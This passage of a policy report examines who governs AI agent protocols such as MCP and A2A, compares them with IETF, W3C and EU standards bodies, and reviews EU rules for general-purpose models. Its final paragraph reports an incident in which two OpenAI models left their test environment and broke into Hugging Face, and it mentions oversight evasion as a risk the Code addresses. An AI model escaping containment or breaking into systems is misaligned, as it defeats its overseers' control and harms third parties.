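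The two Lead Maintainers are David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both of Anthropic. In April, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion and the appointment of Clare Liguori of AWS as a Core Maintainer. Among the other Core Maintainers, Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton work for Anthropic, and Nick Cooper works for OpenAI and represents it on the foundation's board.

Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment to the rules, and it then needs the support of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the approval of a Linux Foundation company. The other six Core Maintainers therefore could not put the veto's abolition to a vote, even if they all wanted it.

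The Agentic AI Foundation warns about projects that are "technically open but effectively controlled by one organization", and MCP comes close to that description. But Anthropic's control is limited because the licence lets anyone copy and modify the specification. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could maintain their own version if Anthropic's employees abused the veto. That would split the network and cost everyone money, so both sides have a reason to compromise. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly produced an extension that lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation.

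Suppose a consumer group wanted MCP to require human approval for every payment. Since July 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) has let anyone propose a change without a fee or a nomination. The group would fill in a template and submit it to the project's public repository. It would then need a maintainer to sponsor the proposal, because the process sets aside drafts that have no sponsor after 180 days. The leader of a working group could also close the proposal for not fitting the project's plans, but would have to give reasons, and the consumer group could appeal to the Core Maintainers.

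If a sponsor takes up a proposal to change the Model Context Protocol (MCP), reviewers discuss it in public comments and the Core Maintainers accept it, reject it or send it back. An accepted proposal becomes final only once it has specification text, working sample code and, if it changes how software visibly behaves, an automated test. The process can be quick. MCP's public index dates the proposal to phase out the protocol's logging feature to 14 April 2026, and the change appeared 15 weeks later, in the version of 28 July.

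Under the Model Context Protocol's testing rules, any developer "may" run the tests and report a score, but nobody has to, so the tests do not amount to enforcement. Proposals that only recommend ways to harden software against attack do not need a test, so the tests are likely to cover security advice least.

### The IETF, W3C and JTC 21

Two older organisations that write internet standards spread control more widely. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no members. Anyone can join its mailing lists and argue about a draft, although most regular participants have employers who pay for their time. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's standards, charges its member organisations, but its groups can invite outside experts, who pay nothing. Cornejo (2025) pointed out the membership fees in *Agentic AI Foundation*, on a W3C mailing list, when another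 participant called the AAIF "pay for access".

| | MCP | IETF | W3C | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Anyone can propose a change; senior maintainers choose the decision-makers | Anyone | Members and invited experts; anyone can comment | Experts appointed by national standards bodies |
| Who approves a text | Core Maintainers, subject to the Lead Maintainers' veto | A steering group, after the working group reaches "rough consensus" | W3C, after its members have reviewed the text | National standards bodies, by vote |
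| Drafts | Public | Public | Public | Confidential until public enquiry |
| Minutes | Working groups must publish notes within 48 hours | Public | Mostly public | Confidential |

The consortia differ most in how they handle objections. An IETF chair decides by judging whether the group has properly dealt with each serious objection, rather than by counting votes. A participant who thinks the chair got this wrong can appeal to the steering group and then to a separate board. At W3C, an unresolved formal objection goes to a council made up largely of people elected by the members. In MCP, an objection can go no higher than the Lead Maintainers, who may have made the original decision.

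JTC 21 is less open than MCP but less subject to control by one company. Anyone can read a proposal to change MCP on the day it is filed, but outsiders cannot read the minutes of the committee drafting JTC 21's human oversight standard. However, no single company's employees can veto that standard, and a dozen national bodies can vote it down. MCP is not fully open either, because its rules allow private channels for some communications and its maintainers try to meet in person every few months. Still, outsiders can trace who proposed a clause in MCP and what reviewers thought of it, and the dispute about capture in JTC 21 lacks that kind of evidence.

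### How browser makers enforce certificate rules

Private rules can be as strict as law if a company that controls access to users enforces them. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate that ties the site's encryption key to its address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser maker decides which authorities to trust. If a browser maker stops trusting an authority, its users see a warning instead of the websites that authority certified.

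Certificate issuers and browser makers agree minimum rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group founded in 2005. The Forum cannot punish issuers that break the rules, but browser makers can stop trusting their certificates. In early 2024 the issuer Entrust found that it had issued thousands of certificates that broke the rules. It was slow to revoke them, although the rules gave it only five days. That June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates from November, citing years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, followed. Entrust sold its public certificate business to its competitor Sectigo in early 2025.

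Google could do this with little harm to itself. Websites could buy certificates from dozens of other issuers, and those already using Entrust could keep their existing certificates until they expired. Public logs of certificates made breaches easy to find. Google also had a good reason to act, because Chrome's users would suffer if a careless issuer vouched for a fake bank. However, Google was not a neutral judge, because it runs its own certificate authority.

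The power to exclude also gave browser makers more influence over the rules than their votes did. In 2019 the Forum's issuers blocked a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. A few months later, Apple announced that its devices would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, so issuers had to comply with it.

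### Why companies could ignore Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a signal that browsers sent to websites to show that a user did not want companies to follow them across the web. In 2011 W3C set up a group to define how websites should respond. Its members included advertisers, browser makers and privacy campaigners, who could not agree on what counted as tracking. When Microsoft decided in 2012 to switch the signal on by default, advertisers argued that it no longer expressed a user's choice. The main American advertising alliance left the group in 2013, and Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work.

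W3C's procedures were more open than the CA/Browser Forum's, but the companies that had to obey the rule would lose money by doing so. A website that ignored the signal still loaded normally and kept its income from targeted advertising, and its visitors could rarely tell. Browser makers could have blocked trackers that ignored the signal, but Google, which makes the most popular browser, earns most of its money from advertising.

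Apple later used its control of the iPhone and its app store to enforce a similar rule. From April 2021 it required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The phone withheld its advertising identifier from apps that did not get permission, and Apple could remove offenders from its store. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Apple had much less to lose because it earns most of its money from devices. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over how it applied the policy, partly because this burdened smaller publishers that depend on advertising.

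A law can take the gatekeeper's place. California requires businesses to honour Global Privacy Control, a newer browser signal that is technically very similar to Do Not Track, as a request not to sell a person's data, and the state can fine companies that ignore it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations that included ignoring the signal.

### Who could shut out an agent

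For agent protocols, the nearest equivalent of a browser maker is a company that an agent or its tools cannot easily do without, and there are several. Most of the public evidence shows these companies setting conditions for entry, with fewer examples of them refusing anyone.

**Model providers** can keep an MCP server out of the directories where their users look for tools. Anthropic's directory policy has required servers to label tools that only read data and tools that can destroy it, although MCP makes those labels optional. OpenAI has named wrong or missing labels as a common reason for rejecting apps submitted to ChatGPT. This is good evidence that a provider can turn a protocol's advice into a requirement for listing. Such requirements apply only to listed tools, so the online shop from the previous section could connect its agent to its own refund server without asking either company.

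A model provider can also cut off access to the model, which would stop most agents at once. Anthropic sharply reduced the coding company Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic used this power against a potential rival's business, not to enforce a safety rule. Providers earn money from each agent that runs on their models, so strict enforcement would cost them more than dropping Entrust cost Google.

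**Operating systems and app stores** are better placed technically to enforce rules because they control what runs on a device. In May 2025 Microsoft announced security requirements for MCP servers to be listed in Windows' registry of tools. Developers would have to sign their code and declare the privileges it needs, and a server could not change its tool definitions while running. The last rule addresses the NSA's warning about trusted servers that later change. In November 2025 Apple added a rule requiring apps to get permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Both companies have long experience of rejecting software, but a business agent that runs on a remote server may never pass through either company's store.

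**Cloud and network companies** could refuse to host or carry an agent. Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft have all built A2A support into their platforms, according to A2A Protocol, but supporting a protocol does not mean refusing customers who ignore its safety advice. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its web crawlers to get around websites' blocks. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic. Perplexity disputed the accusation. The case concerned crawlers that collect web pages, but the same controls could work against agents that hide their identity.

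Websites can refuse agents too. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on Amazon's site without identifying itself as an agent. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing who is using customers' accounts. But it also sells advertising to human shoppers and has its own shopping assistant, so a rule that lets it exclude unidentified agents could also help it exclude competitors.

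**Payment networks** may be the best placed to enforce rules on agents that spend money. They already make shops follow a private data-security standard, PCI DSS, and the banks that process card payments can fine or drop a shop that breaks it. Fraud costs the networks money, so they have a reason to check. Mastercard announced in April 2025 that agents would have to register and pass verification before paying through its Agent Pay service. Visa has published a protocol that lets shops recognise approved agents, and it joined the Agentic AI Foundation as a Gold member in August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Visa's membership is not itself enforcement, however, and neither network has become known for expelling an agent. A network also sees only the payment, so it could reject an unregistered agent but could not tell whether a supervisor had read the complaint behind a €40 refund before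 approving it.

**Insurers** can make it more expensive to run an agent without safeguards, though they cannot disconnect one. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. By contrast, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance for agents to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Boiler insurers once made such inspections work, but they could calculate risks from decades of explosions. Insurers of agents have few comparable records, and a company that does not need cover can ignore their conditions.

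These companies are most likely to enforce rules that protect their own customers or income, such as rules on identity, fraud and malicious tools. They have much less reason to protect people who deal with someone else's agent. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses a customer's refund, the model provider and the cloud company still get paid, and the payment network has no transaction to question.

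## How consortia and formal standards bodies are likely to interact

Protocol consortia and formal standards bodies have reasons to borrow from each other. Most leading agents support MCP, but following it doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity that JTC 21's standards can give. Agents run just as well without JTC 21's standards. Formal bodies have long had procedures for taking in outside texts.

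### Routes to formal status

ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, which can turn an outside organisation's finished text (a "publicly available specification") into an international standard. National standards bodies first vote on whether to recognise the organisation as a submitter, and then vote on each text. A text passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. National bodies can ask for changes, but the organisation can withdraw its text rather than accept them.

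The Linux Foundation has already done this with SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software. Its standards arm, the Joint Development Foundation, became a recognised submitter in 2020, and version 2.2.1 of SPDX became the international standard ISO/IEC 5962 in August 2021. The Linux Foundation also hosts the AAIF, so the maintainers of MCP and A2A could probably submit them through the same arm.

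SPDX's developers released version 2.3 in 2022 and version 3.0 in 2024, while the ISO standard stayed at 2.2.1. MCP changes faster than SPDX. If its maintainers submitted the July 2026 version to ISO in January 2027 and the process took a year, they would have released about two newer versions by the time ISO published it.

A consortium can also go through Ecma International, an industry association in Geneva whose members are mostly companies. An Ecma committee takes on the text and can edit it, and the members then vote. Ecma can send the result straight to JTC 1 for a "fast track" vote by national bodies, under the same majority rules. JavaScript's specification took this path in the 1990s. Ecma adopted CycloneDX, a competitor of SPDX, in 2024 and approved NLIP, a protocol for communicating with AI agents, in December 2025.

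A formal committee can instead refer to the outside text. ISO/IEC 22275, a short standard from 2018, refers to Ecma's JavaScript specification without naming an edition, so the reference automatically covers each new yearly edition. The committee cannot change the text it refers to, but it can set stricter requirements for parts of it in its own standard. For example, a standard on human oversight could require every payment tool to use the optional MCP feature through which a server requests confirmation.

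If a formal standard cited MCP without naming a version, MCP's maintainers could change what the standard required without any vote by national bodies. The Commission cites only a particular edition of a standard, so a harmonised standard would probably have to name one version of MCP, and would start to become outdated when the next version appeared.

Consortia can also gain official recognition for their specifications through public procurement. The 2012 regulation on standardisation, which the European Union (2024) has republished with later amendments, lets the Commission identify ICT specifications from outside the formal standards bodies that public buyers may refer to in their tenders. The Commission first consults a platform of governments, standards bodies and other interested groups. DIGITALEUROPE's *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) describes this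 platform as uniquely valuable because it brings global standards organisations together. In 2014 the Commission identified several internet specifications in this way, including IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses.

To qualify, a specification must come from a non-profit organisation that developed it openly and by consensus, without favouring any one participant. MCP is hosted by a non-profit and its drafts are public, but two employees of one company can veto any change, so the Commission might reasonably doubt that it is developed by consensus.

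| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | Can the text change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly available specification | National bodies in JTC 1 | Roughly a year, plus time to gain recognition as a submitter | Yes, but the submitter can withdraw it |
| Ecma fast track | Ecma's members, then national bodies in JTC 1 | Often two years or more in total | Yes, in Ecma's committee and again after national comments |
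| Reference inside a formal standard | The committee writing that standard, then its national bodies | As long as the formal standard takes | No, but the committee can narrow its options |
| EU identification for procurement | The Commission, after consulting the platform | The regulation sets no deadline | No |

None of these routes leads directly to a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, which still requires a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. MCP's advice that a person "should" be able to refuse a tool call would hardly be enough to meet the human oversight requirements in Article 14.

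### The OOXML vote

The best-known fast track went so badly that it damaged ISO's reputation. In the mid-2000s some governments began to insist on open document formats, and in 2006 JTC 1 approved OpenDocument, the format used by rivals of Microsoft Office. Microsoft needed a standard of its own to keep selling to these governments. It took its format, Office Open XML (OOXML), to Ecma, which approved it in December 2006 with only IBM voting against. Ecma then sent JTC 1 the text, which was about 6,000 pages long.

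National bodies had a month to point out conflicts between OOXML and existing standards, and five months to vote. Companies could join the national committees, and in Sweden more than 20 firms, many of them Microsoft partners, did so just before the vote. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, and said this broke its policy. The Swedish standards body cancelled its vote because one member had voted more than once. Several countries also upgraded to full voting status in JTC 1 shortly before the ballot, and most of them supported OOXML.

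The text still failed in September 2007. Only 17 (53%) of the 32 participating members that voted yes or no were in favour, and 26% of all votes were against. But countries had sent about 3,500 comments, and the rules allowed them to change their votes after a meeting on those comments. Ecma grouped the comments into 1,027 and proposed an answer to each. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008. They had no time to discuss most of the answers, so they settled those in a written vote.

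Enough countries then changed their votes for the standard to pass, with 24 of 32 participating members in favour (75%) and 14% of all votes against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and IEC rejected their appeals in August 2008.

The standard ISO published that November had a "strict" form, which reflected many of the national comments, and a "transitional" form closer to what Office already produced. Office could not save files in the strict form until the 2013 version, so for more than four years the national bodies' improvements to the text had little effect on the product nearly everyone used.

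Vignoli (2026), in *The Politics of Standards*, argues that only the creators of a deliberately complex standard can implement it correctly. He writes for the foundation behind LibreOffice, a competitor of Microsoft Office, so he has a stake in this. But most national committees could not check the 6,000 pages of Microsoft's Office Open XML standard in five months.

MCP is far shorter than OOXML, so a fast track would not repeat the problem of length, and many competing companies have already built products with it. But an MCP submission could receive less technical scrutiny. IBM and Google opposed OOXML and supplied much of the national committees' technical criticism. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon all belong to the foundation that hosts MCP. If they backed a submission together, consumer groups and unions would have to find the faults themselves, and they have few engineers.

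### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation. According to EUbusiness, the proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests and allow greater use of external technical specifications, "under defined conditions and safeguards". Companies could use interim documents to show conformity while a full standard was being prepared. Other standards organisations could do technical work where the need was urgent or highly specialised.

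The Commission estimates that the average standard would then take four years instead of six. That would help makers of slower-changing products, such as lifts, more than makers of agents, since MCP's maintainers plan about eight versions in that time. *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (Bonini, 2026) reports estimated savings of €300 million a year.

The interim documents could help more. CEN already publishes Technical Specifications, lighter documents that can skip the public enquiry. If the Commission could cite one, the provider of a recruitment agent might be able to rely on an early text on human oversight a year or more before the full standard. The small-business association SMEunited told EUbusiness that small firms could gain a presumption of conformity sooner this way. The drawback, as with JTC 21's shortcut of October 2025, is that companies would rely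 on a text that fewer people had checked.

ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek open-source alliance, writes in *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026) that perhaps the most important change in the revision of Regulation 1025/2012 is that the Commission could send its standardisation requests to bodies besides CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. It points out that these other bodies write many of the most important software standards. Adach, of the think tank OpenForum Europe, also expects open-source communities to benefit, and lists among the present system's faults that it is poorly adapted to software.

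The AAIF is a possible candidate, but it would have to accept deadlines and checks that it does not face now. Its members already reach most developers without a request from the European Commission. They would have more reason to accept these conditions if European customers began to demand proof that agents complied with the AI Act.

According to the Greek alliance, another change would require standards bodies to publish a list of all the interested parties that take part in developing each standard. This bears on the argument about who sits on JTC 21, but the list would not show whom the consultants work for unless they also had to name their clients.

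CEN and CENELEC support the aim of faster standards but warn that parts of the proposal could weaken the system. They want to strengthen the system without fragmenting it, according to Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026), an Italian news item. They have a direct interest, because the proposal would open their work to competitors and require free access to standards that their members now sell. But small firms, which do not sell standards, also worry about fragmentation. Their representatives told EUbusiness that using designated outside organisations except as a last resort could cause it, and that free access must not reduce funding for small firms' experts. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the same groups asked in December for stronger representation.

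The proposal is also politically awkward. Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president for industry, said that Europe must set rules and not "simply follow standards designed elsewhere", but American companies designed MCP and A2A, the external specifications that matter most for agents.

Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on the text of the new regulation. The 2012 regulation began to apply 19 months after the Commission proposed it. At the same pace, the new one would apply from May 2028, five months after the AI Act's rules for recruitment agents, so it will probably come too late for the first round of AI standards.

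### Agent work at NIST, the IETF, W3C, ETSI and ISO

The American government relies on industry to lead. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched on 17 February 2026. The programme supports industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, community-maintained open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

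It began with consultations. NIST asked for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments by 2 April on a paper about agent identity and authorisation. The paper considered how existing tools, including MCP, could let an organisation control what its agents may do. NIST also planned sessions from April on what keeps particular industries from adopting agents. It has no power like the Commission's to give a standard legal effect, but federal agencies and their suppliers often follow its guidance. A shop's software supplier might do so too if it also sold to the government.

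The IETF already supplies part of what agent protocols need. MCP's optional login scheme uses OAuth, the IETF's framework for access tokens. It also follows a 2020 IETF document in requiring a client to name the server it wants a token for. Another IETF group is working on a way for automated programs to sign their web requests, so that a site can check who sent them. At W3C, engineers from Google and Microsoft are drafting WebMCP, which would let a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. They work in a community group, whose reports are not W3C standards.

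*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication between the two bodies than one might expect. Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, also lists ISO, IEEE, OASIS, the OpenID Foundation, the Linux Foundation and the United Nations telecoms agency ITU among the organisations working on parts of the problem. The finding is encouraging for engineers who fear competing formats, but it is weaker evidence about politics, because many of the same companies send people to both W3C and the IETF.

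ETSI has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems in general. The revision of the ISO/IEC terminology standard should at least give other committees a common definition of an agent. A company building a refund agent today would get much more practical help from the IETF's documents than from either standard.

### China's part in international standards

China is working through ISO and IEC on a large scale. According to *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), a report on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, officials said on 24 November 2026 that China was leading work on 29 foundational international AI standards and coordinating work on 49 for particular industries. The foundational standards cover areas such as data governance, human-machine interaction and safety. China is also translating 78 of its national AI standards into 12 languages, which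 could make them easier for other countries to adopt.

A country that leads a project usually supplies the editor and the first draft. This gives it the same advantage that companies seek in JTC 21, but other countries still vote on the result. The number of projects is also a poor guide to how many companies will use the finished standards.

A Chinese official claimed at the same event that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a data quality standard whose development China led, as an important technical reference for assessing AI. Individual experts or drafts may use it that way, but that does not amount to citation. If JTC 21's data standard draws on ISO/IEC 5259-4, European providers could follow some of the Chinese-led standard's methods without knowing where they came from.

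### If formal bodies adopt the protocols

MCP or A2A could become an international standard, much as SPDX did. Its backers would gain access to public buyers who ask for formal standards, and some protection abroad, since world trade rules require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. ISO and IEC would gain a text that developers already use.

Submitting MCP to ISO would mean its maintainers give up some control over at least one version, when they can now change the protocol in about 15 weeks without anyone's permission. They have little reason to submit it while business customers buy agents without asking for an ISO standard. The Linux Foundation's SPDX shows that such a specification can become an international standard, but SPDX was about ten years old when it did, and MCP is only two.

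Formal standards bodies seem more likely to adopt small, stable parts, such as the way an agent proves its identity, than a whole protocol. The clearest sign of adoption would be if the maintainers of MCP or A2A submitted a fixed version to JTC 1. An earlier sign would be a large government tender that required a formal standard for agent connections, because it would give the maintainers a reason to submit.

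### If safety standards sit on top of the protocols

Formal bodies could leave message formats to the consortia and write requirements for how companies use those formats. Suppose a harmonised standard required a recruiter to confirm each rejection before an agent sent it. MCP could carry the request for confirmation and the reply. The standard would specify who had to answer, how the provider proved that a person had answered, and how long to keep the record.

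This division suits both sides because neither has to accept the other's procedure. JTC 21 has a mandate to support Articles 9 to 15 but cannot keep up with a protocol that changes twice a year. MCP's maintainers want their protocol to serve every kind of agent, so they leave human approval and record-keeping to developers.

Some evidence already supports this. The drafts on human oversight and logging describe duties and functions that a provider could fulfil with many different protocols. NIST also treats the protocols as a base to build on. MCP's use of OAuth shows that one organisation's specification can rest on another's, although both are technical and their authors share many habits.

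The system is weakest where the two layers meet, because a safety standard may require something that the protocol cannot carry, such as proof that a person sent MCP's standard reply. Within one company, a separate login can supply that proof. When agents from several companies pass a task along, they need a shared way to transmit the proof, and only the protocol's maintainers can provide one that everybody's software will read.

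A new field in MCP or A2A for proof of human approval would therefore be a good sign that consortium protocols and formal standards were becoming linked, especially if its designers had a formal standard in mind. Guidance from JTC 21 on how to meet the oversight standard with a named protocol would be another.

### If the protocols make formal standards irrelevant

A formal standard can lose to a rival even when governments support it. In the 1980s ISO developed a family of networking standards called OSI, which many governments expected to connect the world's computers. The United States required federal agencies to buy OSI products from 1990. But universities and companies were already using TCP/IP, a simpler set of protocols that was free and worked. The government dropped the requirement in 1995, and the internet still runs on TCP/IP.

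The companies behind agent protocols could bring about this result without planning it. They gain each time another developer adopts their protocol. Meanwhile, the formal standards are late, and most providers of high-risk agents can assess themselves without using them. By December 2027, thousands of companies may have built their agents around MCP's defaults. JTC 21 would then be under pressure to write standards that describe what those products already do.

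OSI and TCP/IP did the same job, so a buyer needed only one of them, but MCP cannot replace an accuracy standard. A company that uses software to reject applicants will still have to show an authority that the software works, and it cannot do that with a log of tool calls. Formal standards are therefore much more likely to become irrelevant for connecting agents than for proving that agents are safe, though that proof matters only where a law or a customer demands it.

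Another postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules would strongly suggest that the Act's formal standards will be irrelevant. So would contracts for AI recruitment agents that, a year after the rules apply, name MCP and a security certificate but none of those standards.

### If regions diverge

Governments increasingly treat standards as a matter of national power. NIST's announcement refers to "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", Séjourné says those who set standards shape future markets, and Chinese officials describe moving from taking part in standards-setting to leading it. Each government could favour rules that suit its own companies.

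Safety standards have already begun to diverge. Because EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001, a company that sells agents worldwide may need two management systems or one that satisfies both. Copyright adds to the difficulty, because the Commission must give access to the standards it cites, while ISO and IEC earn money by selling theirs. *Common Specifications*, by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, calls the copyright issue unresolved and warns of fragmentation if the EU adopts its own technical rules before the wider reform.

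The protocols themselves have spread more evenly. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent announced support for MCP in the spring of 2025, within months of its release. A separate Chinese protocol would cut their agents off from tools that developers elsewhere have already built.

In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to support WAPI, its own security standard for Wi-Fi. It suspended the plan in 2004 after the United States objected, and two years later national bodies rejected WAPI in a fast-track vote at JTC 1. China later required WAPI in mobile phones with Wi-Fi, so manufacturers built phones that supported both it and the international standard. Agent standards could develop the same way, with a common protocol everywhere and an extra identity check or log in some countries.

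A government rule that required a national agent protocol and excluded MCP would indicate a deeper split, but extra requirements alone would not, because developers can usually meet them with additional software.

### Which outcome is likeliest

Over the next three years or so, formal bodies will most likely write safety requirements on top of protocols that consortia control. This judgement rests mainly on incentives, because most of the relevant standards are still drafts. Each side can do its part without the other's consent, whereas making MCP a formal standard would require its maintainers to give up speed for a status that few customers request. The safety requirements will probably differ by region even if the protocols do not.

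Delay is the main threat to this forecast. If the oversight and accuracy standards arrive well after December 2027, companies will have settled on their own methods, and a committee made up largely of their employees may be reluctant to change them. The proposal to cite interim documents could shorten the delay in later rounds of standards, but the new regulation will probably not apply in time for this round.

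The forecast also does not cover the many agents that are not high-risk, such as the online shop's refund agent, because the AI Act's safety standards would not add requirements on top of the protocols these agents use.

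## Other ways to set rules for agents

The online shop's refund agent may never have to meet a harmonised standard under the AI Act, and MCP leaves most safety decisions about it to the shop. But the shop still has to obey data protection law, the AI Office supervises the developer of the model inside the agent, and courts can award compensation for some of the harm agents cause. The Commission could itself write the missing technical rules for high-risk agents. China is preparing a compulsory national standard for agents that serve the public.

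### Common specifications

Common specifications are technical rules that the European Commission can adopt when suitable harmonised standards are missing. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission must first have requested standards. The standards bodies must then have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or given fundamental rights too little protection. The Commission cannot adopt common specifications if it has already cited a suitable standard or expects to cite one "within a reasonable period".

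JTC 21 missed its August 2025 deadline, so any dispute over whether the Commission can step in under Article 41 would be about what counts as a reasonable wait for the standards. The human oversight draft has been through enquiry in Germany, and the Commission could plausibly expect to cite a final text in 2027. The Commission has a stronger case for stepping in on accuracy, where drafting is much less advanced. It could not yet use Article 41 for general-purpose models, because by October 2026 it had not requested any standards for them.

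The Commission would have to consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, and national governments could block the specifications. A provider that followed them would gain a presumption of conformity. One that departed from them would have to show that its own solution was at least equivalent, whereas a provider that ignores a harmonised standard only has to show that it meets the Act.

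The Commission's specifications might not last long, because it must repeal any that overlap with a harmonised standard once it cites that standard. The maker of a recruitment agent could redesign the agent's approval screen to meet a specification and then have to check it again a year later against JTC 21's standard.

In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It wanted technical rules that reflect a consensus of industry and society, and thought it could fill the gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This is consistent with the Act's preamble, which describes common specifications as an "exceptional fall back solution" (European Union, 2024).

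The option has stayed open since then. The Commission abandoned its plan to tie the high-risk dates to the availability of standards, but that plan would also have counted common specifications and guidelines, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), still includes common specifications as a way for machinery makers to show that the AI in their machines is safe.

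Medical law offers the best evidence of how such rules work, and that evidence is mixed. The EU has set common specifications for HIV and hepatitis tests since 2002, and renewed them in 2022. The manufacturer of an HIV antibody test must test it on at least 400 samples containing the more common type of the virus, and on thousands of donors' samples to count false positives. Public officials could write a precise rule because laboratories already knew which samples were positive. Nobody has a comparable collection of job applications with known correct decisions for testing AI agents that screen applicants.

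The Commission was much slower with coloured contact lenses, dermal fillers and similar products that have no medical purpose but carry medical risks. The 2017 device law required it to adopt common specifications for them by May 2020, and lawmakers later extended the deadline by a year. The Commission adopted them in December 2022, and the new safety rules could not apply to these products before then. Officials can therefore miss deadlines as badly as a standards committee, even though they don't need companies to reach a consensus.

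Under common specifications, most providers would still assess their own agents, and national authorities would still act after sale. Those authorities were not ready in early 2026. Only eight member states had named their central contact point by March, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

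### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU took a faster route for the models inside agents. The AI Office appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, and about a thousand people and organisations took part. Work began on 30 September 2024 and the Code appeared on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months later and ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

In *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context*, Hallensleben (2025), who chaired JTC 21, explains that the main difference is that the AI Office directed the work on the Code and had the power to decide, whereas national bodies from about 25 countries decide on JTC 21's standards. The Code was probably written faster largely because fewer parties could block it. Its drafters also published three interim drafts, so outsiders could follow the wording more easily than they can in JTC 21.

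The process did not remove the risk of capture by industry. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in 2025 that model developers had separate workshops with the experts leading the work.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks and loss of human control.

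The safety chapter covers several features that turn a model into an agent. Developers assessing systemic risk have to consider the model's autonomy, its use of tools, and its ability to plan far ahead and evade oversight. They should test the model with tools similar to those it will have in use. Signatories also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days of learning about it.

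The chapter lists model identifiers and specialised communication protocols that make networks of agents safer as possible safeguards. Developers can choose other measures, so the Code does not require anyone to add model identifiers to MCP or A2A. But unlike the AI Act's high-risk standards, it gives the companies that control those protocols a regulatory reason to do so.

Other parts of the chapter regulate the company, much as EN 18286 does. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance. It must also give everyone with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. An outsider can more easily check whether a company has assigned these responsibilities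 than whether doing so makes its model safer.

### How the AI Office has enforced the model rules

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order developers to correct problems or withdraw a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaching the Act, not the Code, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

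The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the requests that the Office expects developers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. His firm represents model developers, so he has seen the process from their side. If he is right, the Code has become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it, although it is voluntary and doesn't give them the legal advantage that a cited standard would.

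Incidents involving agents have tested the new powers. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the EU AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office could not yet enforce the Act's rules on models then.

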